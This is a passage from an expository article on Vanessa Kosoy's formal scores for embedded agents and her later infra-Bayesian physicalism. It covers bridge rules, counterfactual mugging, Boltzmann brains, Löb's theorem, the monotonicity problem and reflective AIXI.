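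The commenter then decided that the real problem was the neglect of bridge rules. If N is classical, each number in Y encodes the positions of particles. A quantum state has a different format, so quantum mechanics would have t(H) = 0 and no weight, although an intelligent agent should be able to discover it. The commenter also wanted the formula to penalise complicated bridge rules, so that 1, 2, 3, … plus a gigantic look-up table would not count as a simple universe.

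Kosoy replied that Y is the universe's projection onto N's terms, not the universe itself. H therefore contains both the physics and the bridge rules, and L(H) counts the bits of both, including any look-up table. In a quantum universe, the agent would arrive at a hypothesis that combines quantum mechanics with decoherence theory, which explains why large objects behave classically. The hypothesis would output a classical history, and t(H) would be large because quantum mechanics reproduces the machine's classical behaviour at large scales. There would be a family of such hypotheses, which differ in how the quantum "coin tosses" come out. In Kosoy's view, this is where the probabilities of quantum mechanics enter.

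This answers the objection as long as N describes the machine coarsely enough. A classical N that specified every electron would conflict with quantum physics almost at once.

### Heat and destruction

Soares describes a small game, Heating Up, that no Legg-Hutter environment can represent. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take one prize by a simple action, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires reversing a hash and so takes a great deal of computation. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys itself and the prizes. The Legg-Hutter formula gives two programs the same score if they always produce the same outputs, even if one runs much hotter.

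Kosoy's formula can distinguish them. Let U be a tenth of the number of prizes taken. In a universe of this kind, a program that promptly takes one prize gets a U of 0.1, and one that attacks the hash at full speed gets 0. A program that spreads the work out and lets the processor cool gets 1, if the hardware and the time available allow it. N must include the prizes so that U can count them, but it need not include heat. A hypothesis computes each state of the world from all the earlier ones, including the contents of the machine's tape, so it can make what happens to the box depend on how hard the machine has been working. Soares asks how to identify the actions that an embedded agent "could have taken". The formula requires only the programs that the machine could have contained, and uses logical suppositions to determine what would follow.

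The anvil is a harder test because it stops the machine itself. If N allows for the machine's destruction, U gives a value to a history in which an anvil crushes the machine, as it does to any other history. A program that lets this happen scores badly if losing the machine makes the rest of the history worse.

If N rules out destruction, a hypothesis in which an anvil destroys the machine violates N and loses some weight, but not all of it. With τ = 1,000 and an anvil at step 1,000, it keeps 63 per cent of the weight that its length gives it. But Y still has a place for the machine's state, which must be filled even after the machine is gone. Kosoy calls this the "weak anvil problem". An agent that discovered its own mortality would find that its picture of the world no longer fits, and it is not obvious what it would then do. It might conclude that the machine's "ghost" goes on behaving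 at random. Kosoy therefore recommends an N that permits destruction.

For many choices of N, the QS weights give definite probabilities for what the agent should expect to observe next, which updateless decision theory normally does not provide. But if N allows for the machine's destruction, its sensations after being destroyed are undefined, and so are these probabilities. Kosoy also expects the probabilities to depend heavily on N, so she does not regard them as a general law of what to expect.

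### Counterfactual mugging

The most disputed advice of updateless decision theory concerns a thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

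At this point, paying gains nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing has an expected value of zero. Kosoy's score matches the calculation before the toss because it is an average over hypotheses with either result, with the same program assumed in all of them. She adds the condition that other things are equal, since the computation needed to work this out uses resources and has side effects.

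Which policy is better also depends on the weights. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega appears with probability p and Omega appears otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent.

The score gives a different answer if the agent does not exist in the heads universe. Suppose that in that universe Omega works out what the program would have done and, if it would have paid, creates $10,000 worth of something the agent values. A simple N assumes that the machine exists, and U is defined in N's terms, so the score leaves out the heads universe. It includes the $100 loss but not the gain, so a program that refuses to pay scores higher. Kosoy suggests that one might construct an N in which the agent may or may not exist. Alternatively,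 N could describe the universe by a quantum wavefunction, and U could be an average over the whole wavefunction. The score would then include branches in which the agent is absent.

### Boltzmann brains

In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations will occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of an ordinary life. Some cosmological theories predict that these "Boltzmann brains" vastly outnumber ordinary observers, which seems to imply that any given observer is probably one. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) argue for rejecting such theories.

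Kosoy sees no conceptual problem with Boltzmann brains. A hypothesis about an agent in a vast universe has to specify where the agent is, and specifying the location of a Boltzmann brain takes a very long description, so the hypothesis has little weight even without the penalty for disagreeing with N. The best program would therefore not think that it was a Boltzmann brain. Kosoy doubts that the argument is original, and it has a forerunner in a theory that Hal Finney describes in *Summary of UDASSA*. In that theory, the probability of an experience is the chance that a universal computer running a random program will output it, so a program that simulates a whole world needs extra bits to pick out one observer in it.

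But the argument is weaker than it looks, because there are more long addresses than short ones. If an ordinary machine's address takes 100 bits and a Boltzmann brain's takes 300, each Boltzmann brain has only 2^(−200) of the ordinary machine's weight, but there are 2^200 times as many 300-bit addresses as 100-bit ones. If the same proportion of both kinds led to an observer, the two groups would have equal total weight. The suppression works much better if addresses are coordinates in space and time, since nearly all of them then point to empty space.

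*Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* raises the related worry that a penalty for locating oneself is partly the logarithm of the number of stars, or about 73 bits for 10²² stars. A theory is not supposed to count as less simple merely because it predicts many stars. The penalty cancels out if a suitable machine orbits every star, because the 10²² hypotheses, one for each star, together have as much weight as a single hypothesis that doesn't specify a star. If there is only one machine, the full penalty remains.

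N gives Kosoy a further defence. A brain that falls apart after one step breaks the machine's rules, which divides its weight by about τ again. It also has no time to act, so hypotheses with such a brain add nearly the same amount to every program's score.

### The best program

AIXI has a short definition because it ignores the time and side effects of computation. A physical machine that tried to consider every environment would overheat or still be calculating when the time to act had passed. In Kosoy's framework, every computation takes time and has side effects in the world. The best program of a given length therefore depends on the machine and its surroundings as well as on U, and she found no simple formula for it.

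No computer can calculate the score in general, either. Finding t(H) requires knowing whether a program will ever break N. Running the program can reveal a break, but no general method can prove that one will never occur. Kosoy accepted this because she was defining a standard for evaluating agents, not designing an agent to build, and the Legg-Hutter score is uncomputable too.

A commenter also asked whether the proposal helps an agent trust its own reasoning. Kosoy replied that this problem reappears in the choice of F. A formal system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness, so an agent may be unable to make full use of the system that the formula uses to score it.

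## Kosoy's revision and her later theory

By 8 March 2014, two weeks after the first post, Kosoy had found four faults in her formula and published a second one. The first was that the score depends on a timescale τ whose relevant value is hard to determine. The second was that weighting hypotheses by their agreement with N is a partial update, while under updateless decision theory an agent doesn't update at all. The third was that in the version of counterfactual mugging where the agent doesn't exist in the heads universe, the score leaves out the gain. Acausal trade, in which agents in separate universes cooperate because each can work out what the other would do, raises the same difficulty.

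The fourth fault was that an agent that discovers even a small violation of N very early in history loses all grounds for trusting its own mind. Kosoy doesn't explain why, but the cause seems to be that t(H) records only the first violation. Suppose the agent learns that N held for exactly five steps. Every remaining hypothesis then has the same factor, 1 − e^(−5/τ), so the factor no longer favours any of them. A hypothesis in which the machine works perfectly after one glitch has no advantage over an equally short one in which it breaks down at the next step. Kosoy compares this agent to a Boltzmann brain. Her example is an N that describes a human brain down to its particles. If the brain turns out to be a computer simulation accurate only at the level of molecules, N has been violated even though the brain is working normally.

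### Two universes

The revised version replaces the single history Y with two:

I_U(Q₀) = E_{H_X}[ E_{H_Y}[ E_L( U(Y(H_Y)) | "Q(X(H_X)) = Q₀" ) ] | N ]

H_X and H_Y are separate random programs. H_X computes X, an ideal history in which the machine always obeys N and nothing can damage it. H_X is drawn from the Solomonoff prior, restricted to programs that never violate N. H_Y computes Y, the physical universe, and is drawn from the unrestricted Solomonoff prior. Q extracts the agent's program from X, U gives the value of Y, and E_L is an estimate under logical uncertainty.

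The two universes are connected only by logic. For example, H_X might run a search and load the result into the ideal machine, while a factory computer somewhere in Y runs the same search and loads the result into a real robot. The search has the same result in both places, so supposing that the ideal machine contains Q₀ implies that the robot contains it too. The robot may overheat or lose some of its memory, and Q₀ scores well if it does a lot of good on such imperfect hardware. If nothing in Y corresponds to the search, the supposition makes no difference.

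This removes all four faults. N holds without exception in X and doesn't apply to Y, so the formula needs no τ. The prior over Y involves no update. The heads universe counts even if the agent isn't in it, because U applies to every possible Y and Omega's calculation about the program is logically linked to X. A glitch in the robot is only a difference between the robot and its ideal, so it gives the agent no reason to abandon N.

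However, the link between X and Y may often be weak. The prior over H_X puts most of its weight on short programs, and a short program that fills the machine's tape by a trivial rule has little in common with how real robots get their software.

Kosoy also changed how she handled logical uncertainty. She replaced the depth of analysis D with a method from *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* that generates a random proof by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that a binary digit of U is 1 is the probability that the random proof shows "if the program is Q₀, the digit is 1", given that it shows either this or "if the program is Q₀, the digit is 0". A proof of L bits has weight 2^(−L), so short proofs dominate.

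Suppose the machine in X actually contains a different program from the one assumed in the two sentences. Both sentences then have spurious proofs, which start by refuting that assumption. If these take 50 bits each and a natural proof that the digit is 1 takes 40, the probability of a 1 is 1,025/1,026, or about 99.9 per cent. If the spurious proofs take 40 bits each and the natural proof takes 50, the probability is about 50.02 per cent. The new method therefore has the same weakness as the old one when a program's presence can be disproved in fewer bits than its consequences can be proved.

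### Goals for every possible universe

In the first version, N supplied the terms for stating goals. It no longer can in the revised version, because Y may be any computable sequence of numbers and U must assign a value to every such sequence. Kosoy shows how to extend a familiar goal to all such sequences, using the example of an agent that cares about the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose grid consists of live and dead cells. The agent wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and prefers them to appear sooner.

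She fixes a way to decode any Y into the history of such a grid. If the result obeys the rules of Life, its value is the agent's original utility. Otherwise, she separates the cells that obey the rules from those that violate them, applies the original utility to the first group, and adds a value for the second. That added value may be zero, a constant for each violating cell with a discount for later times, or a constant for each unit of boundary between the two groups. Because the values are added, the agent doesn't act as if it expected its universe to follow the rules of Life, although it may strongly want the universe to do so.

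The choice of decoding is arbitrary, but Kosoy argues that it matters little because, if a universe contains Life under another simple code, a short extra program can translate it into the chosen code. Adding this program divides the universe's weight by a fixed factor.

She also defined a score that doesn't fix the goal in advance. N now describes a machine with a storage device that initially contains a program u for some utility function, and places no other restriction on the device's contents. The score is the same double average as before, except that u, which is read from X and applied to Y, replaces U. It therefore averages over goals as well as universes, and a program scores well if it can read an arbitrary goal and pursue it. In the first version, a similar score was a special case, because the storage device and the world to be valued were both in Y. Kosoy calls the program a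 "proto-agent" because it can't determine which other copies in the multiverse to treat as itself until it has read u.

### Löb's theorem

A score that relies on proofs in a formal system F can underrate agents that also rely on proofs in F. Löb's theorem states that if F proves "if F proves s, then s is true", F also proves s. A consistent F therefore cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in F that the action is safe. If F is sound, the agent is trustworthy, but F cannot prove this in general, so the agent may get a low score. The agent could instead use a weaker system that F can prove sound. But if it must be able to trust a successor it builds, the successor needs a still weaker system, and after enough generations the system is too weak to be useful.

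Later in 2014, Kosoy adapted a remedy by Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism. It adds a symbol κ to the theory, which stands for a natural number whose value the theory leaves open. When κ is greater than 0, a new axiom allows the agent to believe whatever the theory proves, with κ replaced by κ − 1 in the conclusion. Each act of trust uses up one unit of κ, which blocks the circular reasoning in Löb's theorem. In Fallenstein's original scheme, an agent has to prove that its actions are safe for κ steps. It cannot prove an upper limit on κ, so in effect the actions have to be safe forever.

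Kosoy instead gave the agent an oracle for questions of the form "is κ greater than n?". The oracle always answers yes, contrary to what the agent assumes. The agent may take an action if, for some n, it can prove that the action achieves its goal whenever κ is greater than n. She proved that such an agent may build a successor with the same rule, except that the successor takes the oracle's answers to be about κ + 1. The successor may do the same, so the chain never has to end. Her proof covers agents that have no senses and whose goal is either met or not met. She thought the remedy fitted her score neatly but raised questions she did not yet fully understand.

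### Reception

Few people seem to have engaged with the revised version. One reader, whose work on logical uncertainty Kosoy had used, put off reading it for days because of all the abbreviations and asked for more standard terms. Kosoy summarized the idea by comparing it with Legg and Hutter's score, and wrote her next version in words, with symbols only in the final formula.

The most substantial discussion took place under another author's LessWrong post about AIXI, where Wei Dai argued that updateless decision theory makes special bridge rules for agents unnecessary. Logical facts have physical consequences. For instance, Fermat's Last Theorem lets us predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. A decision is also a logical fact, because it is the output of a certain algorithm. An agent therefore needs a way to judge whether a physical system carries out a given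 computation, but any general intelligence needs that anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this solved at most one aspect of the problem. His own formula for updateless decision theory chooses among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so it presupposes a definition of what counts as a sense. He asked what happens when an agent adds a new sensor, which prior over universes to use, how an agent finds the processes in a universe that match its own, how it reasons about a world too large to simulate, and how it modifies itself. Dai replied that reducing a problem to another that has to be solved anyway counts as solving it, but Yudkowsky did not use "solving" in that sense.

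Kosoy answered that her version chooses among programs for an abstract robot, and that it treats input channels and other events in the machine's memory much alike. She applied Solomonoff's prior to the whole universe rather than to sensory data. She had no explicit solution to the other problems, but said that the score already accounts for them, including the limits on computing. This is reasonable for a score, which can reward a program for modifying itself well without specifying how to do it, but Yudkowsky wanted to know how.

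In January 2015, Soares listed Kosoy's first post at the top of the further reading for his MIRI report. In the report, he still described naturalized induction as "not yet well understood" and posed three open questions about which environments an embedded algorithm might face, how to score it in each, and how to weight them. Kosoy answers all three in her first formula, with N, U and QS. But in the comments on his announcement, Soares wrote that nobody yet knew how to define the right naturalized score. He added that attempts to use updateless decision theory to define what would happen if a machine ran a different computation met the usual problems with logical counterfactuals. This definition is also the weakest part of both of Kosoy's formulas.

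### The learning-theoretic agenda

In 2018 Kosoy set out a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which she hopes will help align AI with human values. Her update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), begins with criticisms of AIXI. Several resemble those from 2013 and 2014: AIXI ignores how much computation it needs, its goals concern only what it observes, and its hypotheses give it a privileged place in the universe.

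The agenda also requires guarantees that an agent will learn to do well. Kosoy's 2014 formulas specify which programs are good but don't show that any learning method would find one. Such guarantees are especially hard to prove when none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. An embedded agent's hypotheses are never exactly true because the agent is smaller than the world it has to describe.

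Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is meant for this situation. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and chooses the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. If it can predict only the even-numbered digits of a sequence, it doesn't have to assume anything about the odd ones. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that an ordinary Bayesian who guesses wrongly about the odd digits may fail to learn the even ones too.

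### Physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) applies this approach to naturalized induction. One of its examples shows why bridge rules are a problem. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent describes everything in terms of its pixels, so for it the hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever all my pixels are black" is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. In terms of particles, the same hypothesis is extremely complicated.

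A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from no particular point of view. It is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if a different output would have led to a different physical state. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the program is running with a probability of at least 0.7. The agent knows its own source code and locates itself in the universe by looking for where that code runs and on which inputs. A universe may contain one copy of that code, several or none.

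This works only if the agent is uncertain about the outputs in the way that infra-Bayesianism allows. With ordinary probabilities, the transform degenerates and nearly every program always counts as running.

Goals also concern computations. For example, an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life cares whether the universe runs the computations that produce a history with gliders in it. Kosoy used the same example in 2014, but she decoded the universe into a grid and gave a value to the cells that broke the rules.

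Kosoy and Appel also give a measure of intelligence:

g(G) = −log Pr[a random policy has a loss no greater than G's]

Here G is the agent's source code, loss is the opposite of utility, and the random policy comes from some baseline distribution, such as one that favours simple policies. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that only one policy in 1,024 can match scores 10. Like the 2014 formulas, this one scores a program by how well the world goes under an assumption about what the program does, but it uses only the agent's rank among policies. Universes that the agent cannot affect add the same loss to every policy, so they don't bring the scores closer together as they did with the 2014 formulas. No agent can have an infinite score, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI.

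The theory has no counterparts to N and τ, and it replaces proofs in F with beliefs about computations. Kosoy and Appel also restrict the suppositions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent has to choose a policy even for a copy of itself that someone starts with false memories, but an agent that takes false memories as seriously as real ones cannot learn from experience. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the supposition only to situations in which the agent's earlier decisions actually ran and its computer is working properly.

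### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it is not, because the program might be running in some finer detail of the world. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it disliked a computation, it would have to assume that the computation was running no matter what the agent did. The dislike could then never affect its choices. As a result, the agent behaves as if running more computations could never make things worse.

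For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. But many people can imagine a world that is worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, but they also considered that the theory might be wrong or that one should accept its odd consequences. A year later, Kosoy still called this problem the strongest objection to the theory.

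Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with a "conservative" bridge transform, which in effect treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must be. An agent can then dislike a computation and act to prevent it. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn, because conclusions about what is running might no longer hold when the agent described the world in more detail. Kosoy now considers this kind of change more natural than the original. She still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that it isn't.

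In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists her research group's current priorities as learning that exploits the way the world is built from parts, interactions between several agents, and "metacognitive" agents. Physicalism is not among them, although one of the group's candidate methods for aligning AI is still physicalist. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that a metacognitive agent can run programs and observe their outputs, so it learns about mathematics much as it learns about the rest of the world. This is another approach to logical uncertainty, which Kosoy handled in 2014 first with contradictions and then with proofs.

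### Embedded versions of AIXI

Other researchers have stayed closer to AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that its hypotheses therefore exclude a world that contains another AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the most direct embedded version can fail to learn, but the failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. They also found a partial remedy. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because a program may stop producing output. If these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment. The result probably doesn't extend to environments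 that involve chance, though this is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. Its hypotheses include machines with access to a "reflective oracle", a device that can answer questions about programs that use it. Reflective AIXI is itself such a machine, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. It is also easier to approximate than ordinary AIXI, because a computer can approach the answers of some reflective oracle step by step. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them to be compatible.

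This work addresses the first of the two faults that Kosoy found in the Legg-Hutter framework, the separation between the agent and its world. It treats an agent's actions as products of the same kind of process as everything else. But reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it does not account for games such as Heating Up, in which thinking too hard destroys the prize. Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would handle improving itself.
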